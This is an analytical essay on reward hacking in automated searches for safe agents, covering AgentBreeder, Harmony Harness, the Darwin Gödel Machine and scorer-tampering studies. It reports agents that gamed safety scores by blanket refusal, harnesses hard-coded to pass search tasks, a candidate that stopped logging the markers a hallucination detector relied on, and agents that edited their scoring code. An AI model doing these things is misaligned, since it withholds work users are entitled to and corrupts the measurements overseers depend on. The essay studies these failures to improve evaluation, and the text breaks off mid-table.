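It would help to know that a safety metric and true safety were unhackable, meaning that they never ranked two candidates in opposite orders. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this is a demanding condition. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, where a policy's value is the expected sum of its rewards for the states it visits and the actions it takes, with later rewards discounted. It also assumes that the set of available policies contains an open set, which roughly means that for at least one policy, every small enough change in action probabilities gives another available policy. Under these assumptions, two unhackable rewards must rank all the available policies identically, unless at least one of the rewards gives every policy the same value.

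Suppose the available policies include random mixtures of other policies, and two rewards are unhackable, so that they share a best policy and a worst one. Consider a mixture that plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Its value increases steadily with λ under both rewards, so any other policy π has the same value as the mixture with some λ = a under the first reward and some λ = b under the second. If a and b differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would be better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So a equals b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

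Skalse and colleagues also show that considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still contain an open set.

The theorem does not apply to the finite list of candidates that a design search scores. Unless all the candidates on such a list behave alike, some non-trivial unhackable proxy exists, but the metric in use may not be that proxy. The guarantee also assumes a fixed set of policies, while a proposer keeps adding candidates, and each addition can create a pair that the metric ranks in the wrong order. A single such pair makes the metric hackable, and two hundred candidates form 19,900 pairs.

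A search can still go well when its metric is hackable, because a reversal between two candidates far down the ranking does not affect which candidate wins. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses a base policy as the threshold, is less strict. It is also closer to what people running a search need to know, which is whether the winner is less safe than the seed.

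### Why the Pareto front keeps the top safety scorer

A candidate that games the safety metric often does badly on something else, so scoring helpfulness as well as safety may help expose it. But if the search keeps the whole Pareto front, the extra score cannot remove the candidate with the highest safety score.

Suppose a is the only candidate with the highest safety score. To dominate a, another candidate would have to score at least as high as a on every objective, including safety. No other candidate scores as high on safety, so none dominates a, and a is on the front. The proof doesn't use the other objectives, so it holds however many there are and however badly a scores on them.

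Consider three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Safety score | Ordinary tasks solved | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 78% | 70% | 91% |
| E | 75% | 68% | 90% |
| F | 96% | 35% | 4% |

F gets its 96% safety score by refusing almost everything. On the first two objectives, D dominates E, and the Pareto front consists of D and F. Adding helpfulness as an objective doesn't change the front, because D still beats E on every objective and neither reaches F's safety score. The front therefore includes F but excludes E, which is almost as good as D in every respect.

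Helpfulness can still affect the final choice. Adding the three scores gives D 239 points and F 135, and a rule that compares each candidate's weakest score also picks D. A rule that takes the safest candidate on the front picks F. A minimum helpfulness score, say 50%, would remove F from the search because a high safety score couldn't make up for the shortfall.

The proof does not cover ties, which are quite likely when scores are capped at 100%. If F and an honest design both scored 100% for safety and the honest design did better on the other objectives, it would dominate F. At least one of the tied candidates always stays on the front, but it may not be a gamed one. A gamed candidate is therefore safest from removal when no honest design can match its safety score.

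Zheng, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Weak Pareto Boundary*, study a related problem in evolutionary optimisation: "dominance-resistant solutions", which do very well on some objectives and very badly on others. They measure a solution's resistance by how unlikely a randomly drawn solution is to dominate it. Unlike F, many of these solutions are not on the true front, and a better solution exists that the algorithm has not found. But as with F, the algorithm keeps them and breeds from them, which tends to produce more of the same kind nearby. In the example with D, E and F, a search that chose evenly among the candidates on the front would start half of its next mutations from F. In tests on artificial problems, Zheng and colleagues found no existing algorithm that coped with every version of the difficulty dominance-resistant solutions cause.

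## Agents that score as safe by refusing or saying nothing useful

Candidate F in the last example, which refused almost everything, resembles an agent found in a real search by AgentBreeder, a program that Rosser and Foerster presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. AgentBreeder searches for agents that are both capable and safe. The agent with the highest safety score gave harmless answers to 95.2% of attack prompts, compared with 18.0% to 40.8% for the seed designs. After looking more closely, Rosser and Foerster concluded that this agent had gamed the safety metric.

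### How AgentBreeder searches

The seven seeds are hand-written methods for getting better answers out of a model. Chain-of-Thought has the model reason in writing before it answers, and Self-Consistency takes a vote over several such attempts. In Self-Refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer, while Debate has several copies of the model argue. In Step-Back Abstraction, the model first considers the general principles behind the question. Quality-Diversity collects several different answers and then settles on one, and Role Assignment picks a suitable expert for the model to play.

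Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times, pairing the safety metric with a different capability benchmark each time. The benchmarks were DROP, which tests reading comprehension with short free-form answers; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects; and GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed 200 new designs per run, and the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The three runs and their evaluations cost about $600.

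To keep the population varied, the program turns each design's name and code into a list of 12 numbers and groups designs with similar numbers into clusters. It computes a separate Pareto front of capability and safety for each cluster, then draws parents at random from all the fronts. A gamed design therefore competes only with designs in its own cluster. Ties aside, the design with the highest safety score in each cluster stays on that cluster's front, so the search keeps one such design per cluster instead of one in the whole population.

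Rosser and Foerster took their attack prompts from the part of SaladData, a safety benchmark, in which jailbreak methods disguise the harmful questions. According to their slides, the prompts covered six kinds of attack and had already drawn harmful responses from the base model, which helps explain the seeds' low scores. After the search, they tested the selected designs on 250 held-out attack prompts.

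Rosser and Foerster also ran the selected designs on a third test, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, on health, law, finance and other subjects. They used it as a helpfulness score, to catch designs that were safe only in a trivial way. They did not use it to guide the search.

### The agent that scored 95.2%

These are some of the held-out results, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals:

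| Design | Capability | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought seed | GPQA 31.2 ± 5.6 | 29.2 ± 5.6 | 86.8 ± 3.6 |
| Safest in GPQA run | GPQA 31.2 ± 6.0 | 95.2 ± 2.4 | 49.6 ± 6.4 |
| Most capable in GPQA run | GPQA 39.2 ± 5.6 | 52.0 ± 6.8 | 57.6 ± 6.4 |
| Safest in MMLU run | MMLU 84.0 ± 4.4 | 84.4 ± 4.0 | 76.0 ± 5.2 |
| Safest in DROP run | DROP 62.0 ± 4.8 | 86.0 ± 4.0 | 83.6 ± 4.4 |

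All seven seeds scored about 86% on helpfulness. The safest design in the GPQA run scored 49.6%, a relative drop of 43%. Rosser and Foerster say such designs find a trivial solution, such as answering any question outside their domain with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

The other two runs show that an agent can score high on safety without losing much helpfulness. The safest DROP design scored close to the seeds on TruthfulQA, although its reading comprehension was about as poor as the weakest seed's (61.4%). The safest MMLU design kept its MMLU score but lost about ten points of helpfulness.

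### Why refusing raises the safety score

A judge model that checks answers against a list of principles will not penalize an apologetic refusal. Every prompt in the safety test is an attack, so refusing is always correct, and an agent can score perfectly without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose an agent with a safety score of s starts refusing a share q of all requests, whatever they contain, and otherwise behaves as before. Its new safety score is

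S = q + (1 − q)s.

Refusing more requests always raises the safety score S, and the gain is largest for the least safe agents. The seed agents averaged about 28%, so a typical seed agent that refused half of all requests at random would score about 64%.

The capability questions don't expose this because the agent can tell them apart from attack prompts. AgentBreeder passes each task to the agent's code along with the required answer format, such as a single letter. Unlike most attack prompts, GPQA questions are about science and require a letter, so an agent can answer all of them, decline everything else and do well on both scores that guide the search.

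Another reason GPQA is a weak check is that guessing among four options gives 25% and the seeds scored only 28.4% to 32.4%, so even a badly broken agent would have lost little. The same damage would have been obvious on DROP, where guessing scores almost nothing. The clearest case of gaming came from the GPQA run, but this could be a coincidence because there was only one run per benchmark.

The formula also suggests that "blanket refusal" only roughly describes what the 95.2% agent did. If refusals explain its whole loss of helpfulness, it declined about 43% of the TruthfulQA questions. Refusing 43% of the attack prompts at random would have given it a safety score of about 59%. To reach 95.2%, it would have had to refuse about 93% of them. It must have treated the two kinds of question differently, either because it recognised some of the attacks as harmful or because it reacted to their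 topic, wording or required format. Only recognising harm would make it safer in a useful sense. Testing it on harmless questions written in the same style as the attacks, like those in over-refusal tests, would help to separate the explanations.

The most capable GPQA design has scores much closer to what random refusal would produce. It lost about a third of its helpfulness. Refusing a third of all requests at random would give a safety score of about 52%, and its measured score was 52.0%. The match may be luck, since each score has a margin of error of six points or more. But on the two scores that guided the search, the design looked better than the Chain-of-Thought seed, with capability up by eight points and safety up by 23.

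### Where the refusals may have come from

When AgentBreeder mutates a design, it gives the proposer a random instruction from a list that Rosser and Foerster wrote. The list has 18 instructions aimed at capability and seven aimed at safety. One of the safety instructions is to add a fail-safe that returns a default output when it detects unethical behaviour or harmful patterns. If the detector is too sensitive, the agent will give the default output to harmless questions too.

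About two thirds of the 200 new designs in a run are mutations. If every instruction is equally likely, the proposer receives the fail-safe instruction about five times per run, and has a less than 1% chance of never receiving it. Another instruction is to restrict each agent to its designated responsibilities, which sounds close to describing an agent that declines questions outside its domain.

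Either instruction may have led to the gamed design, but this is an inference. Rosser and Foerster do not trace the design's lineage, and the proposer could have come up with a refusal rule unprompted. They print the code of only one discovered design, a panel of physics, biology and chemistry experts with a devil's advocate and a final validator, and nothing in it refuses to answer. One test would be to repeat the GPQA run several times with and without the fail-safe instruction and count the designs that refuse harmless questions. At about $200 a run, three runs with the instruction and three without would cost roughly $1,200.

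### High safety scores that nobody searched for

Some agents scored well on SaladData although no one had selected them for safety. Hu and colleagues' search optimised only capability. Rosser and Foerster ran its best designs on GPT-4o mini and tested them on 500 held-out samples. The designs for DROP, GPQA and MMLU scored 57.0, 61.0 and 76.4 for safety. When Rosser and Foerster ran AgentBreeder with capability as the only objective, its designs scored 39.4, 43.8 and 58.0. The three seeds in the same comparison scored between 17.8 and 55.6.

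Rosser and Foerster conclude that a search that ignores safety doesn't strongly push agents towards safe or unsafe behaviour. That may be true on average, but it doesn't explain how an agent built for exam questions scored 76.4% on safety, only eight points below the best design from the MMLU run that selected for safety.

One possible explanation is that these agents say very little. In instructions adapted from Hu and colleagues, Rosser and Foerster warn AgentBreeder's proposer that an answer in the wrong format will score very low. They suggest adding a final agent to convert the answer to the required format, and they tell the proposer to keep reasoning out of the answer. If an agent like this answers an attack prompt with only a letter or a short phrase, the response is unhelpful without being a refusal, and the judge has almost nothing to mark as harmful.

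The improvement may instead be real, because several rounds of restating and discussing a request could remove the wording that disguised it, so that the model recognises it as harmful. The comparison includes no helpfulness scores, so it can't show which explanation is right. Even a helpfulness test that accepted short answers would miss the problem, because an agent that always replies in one word could pass it.

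Even in a run where Rosser and Foerster rewarded harmful answers, the design with the best DROP score gave harmful answers to only 26.0% of prompts, fewer than any seed. DROP answers are short, which fits the first explanation, but this design has no helpfulness score either.

The safety measurement may also be less stable than the confidence intervals suggest. The Role Assignment seed scored 18.0% for safety in one experiment. In another, which counted harmful answers, it scored 46.4% for harm, which implies about 54% for safety. The other six seeds' safety scores differ by no more than eight points between the two experiments. Whatever its cause, Role Assignment's gap of nearly 36 points is far larger than the stated margins of about six points and as large as some of the differences that need explaining.

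### How answer format and agent structure change the score

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much a safety score depends on how a question reaches the model. The study covers 60,112 scored answers from six early-2026 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, the ability to refuse the right requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses). They don't include disguised attacks like those in SaladData, so the results apply to AgentBreeder only by analogy.

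For the format comparison, Gringras put the same 220 items to five models as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The safety scores rose by 5 to 20 points when the answer options were removed, while the general-knowledge score fell. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the differences reflect the change in scoring method as well as any change in the models' behaviour. Anyone running a search would have the same problem, because a candidate that rewords a question or drops its answer options can gain or lose several points of measured safety with no change in how careful it is.

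The study's main experiment compared direct questioning with three common agent structures. ReAct lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. In the critic structure, a second copy of the model reviews the first one's answer for bias, sycophancy, errors and unsafe content. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, sends each to a separate worker call and merges the results. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the safety rate was 75.9% for direct questioning, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

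The critic had a small effect on average, but it substantially lowered accuracy on one type of question in BBQ, the bias benchmark. Each BBQ question is about a short passage describing people from different social groups. Some passages contain the answer, while others leave it open, and the right response is then that it can't be determined. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the open passages but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the answerable ones. A safety metric that used only the open passages would show a small improvement.

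A further experiment on 300 BBQ items suggests that the critic's instructions cause this, not the extra model calls. Gringras built three chains that each made four calls and differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. The mildest chain changed accuracy by less than four points in every model. The strongest lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. On answerable questions, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% with direct questioning to 31.6% with the strongest chain. These results are descriptive, without significance tests.

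Under map-reduce, when the model split a multiple-choice question into parts, the workers almost never received the answer options. TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.2% on average, and by 37.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras tested five models with the options restored. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss on TruthfulQA and BBQ for four of them, but none of it for Llama 4. About 92% of the errors under map-reduce were confident wrong answers.

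This slightly weakens the evidence against the 95.2% agent. Its TruthfulQA score was 37 points below the Chain-of-Thought seed's, and DeepSeek's score fell by about as much from a change of structure alone. If the two studies posed the questions in a similar way, a low TruthfulQA score could come from a design that garbles questions or from one that declines them. Garbled answers to attack prompts might also look harmless to a judge. Reading a sample of the agent's answers would settle which it was. Counting apologetic phrases automatically is less reliable. Gringras found that a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

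The average effects of agent structure in Gringras's study are very small compared with AgentBreeder's gains of 50 points or more. Structure explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The two studies' results are compatible because Gringras tested three fixed structures, while AgentBreeder picked the most extreme scorer out of about 200. Individual effects in Gringras's study were much larger than the averages. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's rate of resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points on the same items. A design that wins a search with one model may therefore fail to improve another model's results.

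Gringras used Opus 4.6 as the main tool for building the tests, then tested Opus on them, and calls for an independent replication. Excluding Opus reduces the loss from map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### Unsafe, or only useless?

One could still argue that an agent which refuses everything is safe, because attack success rate measures harm and this agent does none. Someone worried about agents helping to make a pathogen would rather leave a homework question unanswered than risk a harmful answer that can't be taken back. Over-refusal is also easier to notice, because users complain about it, while people who obtain harmful help keep quiet. Declining everything outside a narrow field can also be deliberate, since a company that wants an agent only for science questions might ask for the behaviour that Rosser and Foerster describe.

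An agent that refuses every request has the same attack success rate as one that is switched off. People search over agent designs because they want an agent to do some job, and a design that stops doing the job hasn't made the job safe. Its users will probably go back to the seed design or switch to another agent, and the harm in practice will then be whatever that agent causes. In some jobs, refusing is itself dangerous, for example when an agent stops halfway through restoring a hospital's database.

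The argument about switching the agent off seems decisive against any claim that a search has made a useful agent safer, but it doesn't show that refusal is worthless. Refusing too often may be the right tradeoff when a request is dangerous enough, and a company with a narrow purpose can reasonably judge the agent only on tasks within that purpose.

Even in the narrow sense of safety, the 95.2% agent may be less safe than its score suggests. If it refuses because of a question's topic or format, an attacker could get past it by writing a harmful chemistry question as multiple-choice, and testing with SaladData's attack prompts would not reveal this. The agent would still probably help with fewer harmful requests than the seeds do, so in the narrow sense T rose and the agent isn't gamed under the definition with S and T. In the broader sense, avoiding harm while doing the work, whether the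 agent is gamed depends on how much lost work a given reduction in harm is worth.

A metric for the broader meaning has to include harmless requests, and the choice of those requests matters as much as the formula. Take the average of the safety and helpfulness scores, which is close to what Mukherjee and Tanjim use. If an agent with safety s and helpfulness h starts refusing a share q of everything, safety rises by q(1 − s) and helpfulness falls by qh. The average goes down as long as

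h > 1 − s,

meaning that the agent helps with harmless requests more often than it fails on attacks. AgentBreeder's seeds meet this condition, with h at about 86% and 1 − s at about 72%, so refusing at random would have lowered their average.

The 95.2% agent still averages 72.4%, while the best seed averages 63.0%. The 95.2% agent avoids the penalty because it refused far fewer TruthfulQA questions than attack prompts, and TruthfulQA questions look nothing like jailbreaks. An agent that refuses prompts based on their appearance would also refuse harmless requests that match the attacks in topic, length and style, so testing on such requests would reveal this behavior.

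If a search uses a minimum helpfulness score instead, someone has to choose that minimum. The 50% minimum from the example with candidate F would have removed the 95.2% agent by less than half a point, well within its margin of error. A minimum ten points below the seeds' average would have removed that agent by a clear margin, and the safest MMLU design would have scored almost exactly the minimum.

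## Agents fitted to the test tasks or able to change the scoring

Testing an agent on harmless requests can show that it refuses too much. But the test won't detect an agent that does its work but is safe only on the tasks in the search set, or one that has interfered with the scoring. Researchers have found both problems in searches for agents that write secure code, where real exploits replace a judge model.

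### The Harmony Harness experiments

Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues' search system, searches for agents that write code that works and withstands attack. Most of the experiments use SecRepoBench, a benchmark made from real C and C++ projects. Each task hides a region of a project's code, and the agent has to fill it in. The agent fully succeeds if its code passes the project's tests and stops an exploit aimed at that region.

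The agent never sees the exploit while it works. The proposer has more information because it reads records of earlier attempts on the search tasks, including failed tests and crash traces.

Yu and colleagues used three sets of 30 tasks, one for the search and two held out. The similar held-out set had new tasks from the same crash families as the search set, while the dissimilar one had tasks from crash families absent from the search set. Gemini 3.6 Flash both wrote the harnesses and ran inside them. A second group of experiments used BaxBench, where the agent writes complete web backends, with 28 tasks in each set.

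To limit fitting, Harmony Harness files every tool, prompt and piece of control code as either general or specific to one benchmark. The proposer has instructions to keep facts about the benchmark, such as port numbers and framework names, out of the general parts, which must detect them at run time. An editing step called "generalize" looks for misplaced parts and moves or rewrites them. When a harness runs on a different benchmark, only its general parts load.

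Yu and colleagues compared their system with Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They ran both from the published code, but with their own tasks and scorer. DGM is a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code. It keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, and any version in the archive can become a parent. In this comparison, DGM received a single reward that combined functionality and security.

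### How much of the security gain survived

These are the shares of SecRepoBench tasks on which the agent's code stopped the exploit, in percent:

| Search method | Search set | Similar held-out | Dissimilar held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed harness) | 56.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Meta-Harness, functionality only | 60.0 | 60.0 | 43.3 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Meta-Harness, both | 73.3 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
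| DGM, both | 76.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Harmony Harness, both | 93.3 | 93.3 | 66.7 |

DGM's design gained 20.0 points over the seed harness on the search set but kept none of that gain on the dissimilar tasks. Harmony Harness's design gained 36.6 points and kept 20.0 of them (55%). The rate of full success (code that is both working and secure) on the dissimilar tasks was 36.7% for the seed harness, 33.3% for DGM's design and 66.7% for Harmony Harness's design.

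A distribution shift, meaning a change in the kind of task, can't be the main reason DGM lost its gain, although Yu and colleagues present the losses that way. DGM's design suited the 30 search tasks but was already no better than the seed on new tasks with familiar kinds of crash. Harmony Harness's gain shrank from 36.6 points to 26.6 on similar tasks and 20.0 on dissimilar ones, so most of its loss also came from moving to new tasks of the same kind.

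One task is worth 3.3 points, so many of these differences are tiny. Both versions of Meta-Harness that selected for security kept 3.3 points (one task) on the dissimilar tasks. Harmony Harness kept 20 points (six tasks). If it secured six tasks that the seed had failed and lost none, chance would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time. If it gained seven and lost one, that probability would be 7%. The paper doesn't include the task-by-task comparison needed to tell how many tasks it gained and lost.

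Yu and colleagues describe every rate as the mean of three runs but don't report how much the runs varied. Such a mean can fall between whole numbers of tasks, yet all 54 SecRepoBench rates in the main comparison correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 30. That would be unlikely if the runs varied at all, so the averaging is less reassuring than it sounds.

The optimiser's curse could explain part of DGM's vanished gain. If a search scored 20 equally good harnesses once each on 30 tasks, and each harness had a 57% chance of success on every task, the winner's score would on average be about 17 percentage points above its true success rate. Real harnesses probably vary less from run to run, because some tasks are always easy and others always hard. But a search on only 30 tasks could still easily pick a winner that is no better than the seed.

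DGM did slightly better on BaxBench, where one task is worth 3.6 points. It kept 3.6 of its 10.7 points on dissimilar tasks, while Harmony Harness kept 10.7 of 21.4. DGM's gain on similar tasks was again zero.

These results for DGM also come from researchers promoting a rival system. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DGM's improvements did carry over. An agent evolved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of Python programming tasks, solved 28.9% of the tasks in a different coding benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. That search scored agents only on coding ability and tested the best candidates on 200 tasks instead of 30. The zero in the table is therefore better evidence about selecting for security on a small search set than about DGM in general.

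A poorly fitted harness can perform worse than the seed harness from which the search started. Yu and colleagues took the harness that Meta-Harness had evolved on BaxBench and ran it on SecRepoBench. Code written with it stopped 43.3% of exploits, compared with 56.7% for the seed. The harness that Harmony Harness had evolved on BaxBench, with only its general parts loaded, stopped 80.0%.

### Fixes written for the search tasks

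Yu and colleagues repeatedly found fixes for the search tasks written into the code of the designs that DGM produced. One design assumed that every task involved an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory beyond the space reserved for its data, and that the bug was always in the code for decoding UTF-8 text. Another contained a ready-made series of fixes for out-of-bounds writes. A third assumed that every program reserved slightly too little memory for text in UCS-2, an older encoding.

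Such assumptions are valuable because the agent can't see the exploit and has to guess what kind of weakness to guard against. A proposer that has studied the crashes can write a good guess into the harness, and the guess is right often enough on the search set for the design to survive. The harness therefore gives the agent information from the proposer that the agent was supposed to work without.

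This differs from blanket refusal because the search score may be accurate for the tasks it covers. If the agent adds the right check to a UTF-8 decoder, that decoder is more secure, but this doesn't show that the agent will write secure code elsewhere. In the earlier notation, S rises on the search set while T, the agent's safety where people will use it, stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues argue that some adaptation to the task is expected and even desirable, since different kinds of work need different tools. For example, a company whose software mostly decodes text might want an agent that always looks for decoding bugs. But a useful specialist should at least beat the seed on new tasks in its specialty, and DGM's designs did not.

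Fitting can be less obvious than a hard-coded fix. Yu and colleagues planted several subtler forms in harnesses to test a model that reviews each edit for overfitting. A proposer might tune the number of retries to the search tasks, or add advice to the prompt that holds only for the search set's mix of crashes. It might also have the agent disable the code that the exploit can reach, which sacrifices working features for a better security score, much as a refusing agent sacrifices helpfulness.

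Yu and colleagues saw no hard-coded fixes of this kind in their own runs, and they credit the generalize step. Their direct test of the step is weak. They compared searches with and without it on only six tasks, all from the search set, and it raised the best full-success rate by one task in each of two settings. By their own account, refiling a part correctly leaves the search score unchanged and helps only on held-out tasks. They suggest that the step gave later edits a sounder base. This may be true, but a higher search score isn't evidence that the harness fits the search tasks less closely.

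A separate comparison using held-out tasks is more informative. Averaged over the similar and dissimilar sets, the full-success rates were:

| What the search could change | Held-out full success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (seed harness) | 43.3% |
| Whole harness, rewritten at once | 35.0% |
| Tools only | 40.0% |
| Prompts, skills and control code only | 48.3% |
| Both, edited separately | 58.3% |
| Both, plus a new plan for each task | 76.7% |

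Planning each task separately added about 18 points, nearly as much as the 23-point difference between rewriting the whole harness and editing its parts. The best harness compiles and starts the program, runs a hardening step for each class of weakness, and keeps a copy of the last working version. An agent can apply all of these steps to a bug that nobody saw during the search, so a real improvement is plausible. The evolved harness also used about 63,000 tokens per task on BaxBench, twice as many as the seed.

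There is weak evidence that fitting increases as a search continues. In a run without the per-task planning, the best second-generation harness stopped 63.3% of exploits on the dissimilar tasks, and the best third-generation harness stopped 50.0%. On the similar tasks, the rate rose from 80.0% to 83.3%. The drop on the dissimilar tasks is four tasks in a single comparison, so it may be noise.

### A perfect score for insecure code

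In one variant of the search, the proposer could read the scorer's raw error output, and the search accepted any new harness whose functional pass rate did not fall. The winning harness had a full-success rate of 100% on the 30 search tasks, meaning that every task was scored as functional and every exploit as failed. The seed harness's rate on the same tasks was 46.7%. But when Yu and colleagues read the records of the winning harness's runs, they found that its code was not secure.

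The harness had not altered the scorer, which was protected throughout the run, and the evaluator did compile the code and run the exploits. But an exploit tests only one attack, and code can stop that attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Suppose a program copies a name into a 256-byte buffer, and the exploit sends a 5,000-byte name. A check that rejects names of exactly 5,000 bytes will stop the exploit, but a 4,999-byte name will still overflow the buffer. A proposer that reads detailed error output could learn enough about each exploit to write such narrow patches into the harness.

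That example is invented, because Yu and colleagues don't show the insecure code or explain how it passed. They blame the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same tasks that the proposer was working on. But the rule as they describe it depended only on functionality, so it didn't reward security and can't be the whole explanation. The raw error output seems a likelier source of the perfect security score. The variant changed both the feedback and the acceptance rule, so separating their effects would take another run with the same rule but without the raw output.

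Held-out tasks would help here, even though each also has only one exploit, because a proposer can't write a patch specific to an exploit it has never seen. To pass, the agent would have to write code that resists an attack it wasn't prepared for, or succeed by luck.

The paper's tables don't include a held-out score for this run. A 100% score in one table comes from a different experiment, on six tasks. Yu and colleagues write only that the transferred security "is nothing", which presumably means no gain over the seed. The evidence is therefore one run and their reading of the code. If that reading is correct, the run shows that insecure code can get a perfect score from real exploits, but not how often this happens.

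For this reason, Yu and colleagues base their claims about their own system on its results on held-out tasks and its transfer to other benchmarks, not on its 93.3% security score on the search set.

### Removing the markers a detector relied on

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement, which the fitted designs did not do. Zhang and colleagues report a case from their experiments with DGM.

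One DGM experiment tested whether the system could fix a fault in its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result as ordinary text. In one example, it reported that it had run six tests and that all had passed, when it had run none. An agent with this fault could hand over broken code with a convincing account of tests it never ran.

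To measure the fault, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code add markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each candidate worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to two points on each. It earned the first point if the detector found no imitation, and the second if it also used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

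After 150 iterations, two candidates stood out. Candidate 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the model's text. Candidate 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it left the fault in place and stopped logging the markers that the detector relied on, although its instructions said to leave them alone.

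A search that took only the highest score would have chosen candidate 114. The candidate also reached that score quickly, as expected if disabling a measurement takes fewer edits than fixing the fault. A single run with three tasks can't establish how general this pattern is.

The edit replaced the marked entries with a neater data structure, and its comment describes the change as a move to a structured format. A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for could easily approve it as a cleanup. The report of the case doesn't show whether the proposer understood that the change would disable the detector.

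The better candidate, 96, deleted imaginary tool calls from the text. This doesn't stop the model from inventing them, but it can stop the agent from acting on a false result or passing it on to a user. That is a real improvement if T is meant to measure the reliability of the whole agent, but the improvement is much less clear if T is meant to measure the model's own tendency to invent results.

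Zhang and colleagues had hidden the functions that checked for hallucination from the agent while it modified itself. They found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible, so hiding them helped. It wasn't enough here because the functions relied on a log that the agent wrote, using code it could rewrite. Recording tool calls in software outside the agent's code would have closed this particular gap.

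DGM also ran under time limits and in a sandbox, a closed environment that kept it from affecting the host computer, but neither safeguard prevents a candidate from changing its own log. The archive was more useful because it preserved each candidate's ancestry and code changes, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to find the edit that removed the markers.

A scorer that relies on what an agent reports about itself can fail even if the agent does not tamper with it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) audits a published benchmark for agents that use tools to handle trade data. The scorer checked the answer's format and the agent's description of its own work, but it did not compare the submitted values with the correct ones. A fabricated set of records and the correct set both scored 0.987, so a search that used this scorer would not have favored an honest agent over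 one that fabricated its records.

### Write access to the scorer

An agent can interfere most directly by editing the code that computes the score. Yu and colleagues tested this by running a search without their usual protections. The agent immediately edited the scoring code, and the run then scored 100% on every measure. Such a result gives no information about the agent's safety, because the score no longer depends on the code the agent writes.

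These systems usually keep the harness separate from everything that scores it. Each evaluation runs in its own container, an isolated environment with no network access and limited computing power, memory and time. The reference solutions and held-out tasks are never in the container, so the agent can't read them. Before each edit by the proposer, the system saves a copy of the scoring program, task definitions and tests, and it always restores them afterwards. The proposer can rewrite any part of the harness, but any changes it makes to the scoring files are undone before the next evaluation.

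The harness also contains its own quick tests, which catch broken designs before the expensive evaluation. The proposer is allowed to edit these tests, and the easiest way to get past a failing one is to delete it. Yu and colleagues therefore check that the child still has every named test in the parent.

According to Yu and colleagues, the published code for Meta-Harness has no firm rule protecting the scoring files, so whoever runs it has to supply that protection from outside. *BenchShield* (2026) argues more broadly that benchmark frameworks standardise how agents run but leave unclear which parts of an evaluation an agent must not touch. It reports that agents have exploited such gaps in coding, terminal, web and desktop benchmarks by tampering with the evaluation's state or reading hidden answers. It proposes software that derives these limits from the benchmark's files and checks whether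 a given run violated them.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide to the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, gives users similar advice. It recommends confirming that code outside the section open to evolution has not changed, and rejecting programs that use certain operations, such as running arbitrary code or inspecting the surrounding system. The guide also warns that a program may find unusual inputs, such as numbers at the limits of the computer's precision, that make the scorer return too high a value. Write protection can't prevent this, because the scorer is intact but wrong for those inputs. This is one reason the guide recommends testing the winning programs on held-out data.

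Isolation also depends on the container being secure. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying to understand their scorer. This suggests that a more capable agent may look outside its assigned workspace for a way to reach the scorer.

### How often agents tamper when they can

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured tampering by comparing the score reported by the agent's workspace with a reference score for the same work. In the protected settings, the reference score came from a clean copy of the scoring code outside the workspace. The agents had to improve machine-learning models for credit risk, image classification and the sentiment of short texts. Each attempt began with a fresh workspace, and the software logged every edit and every file that the training code read.

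The experiment separates two kinds of cheating. An agent can change the scoring code, or its training code can read the test data that it is supposed to predict. Atinafu and Cohen tried every combination of protections against a scripted attacker that attempted both, with 120 attempts per combination for each of two language models:

| Protection | Scorer tampering succeeded | Test-data access succeeded |
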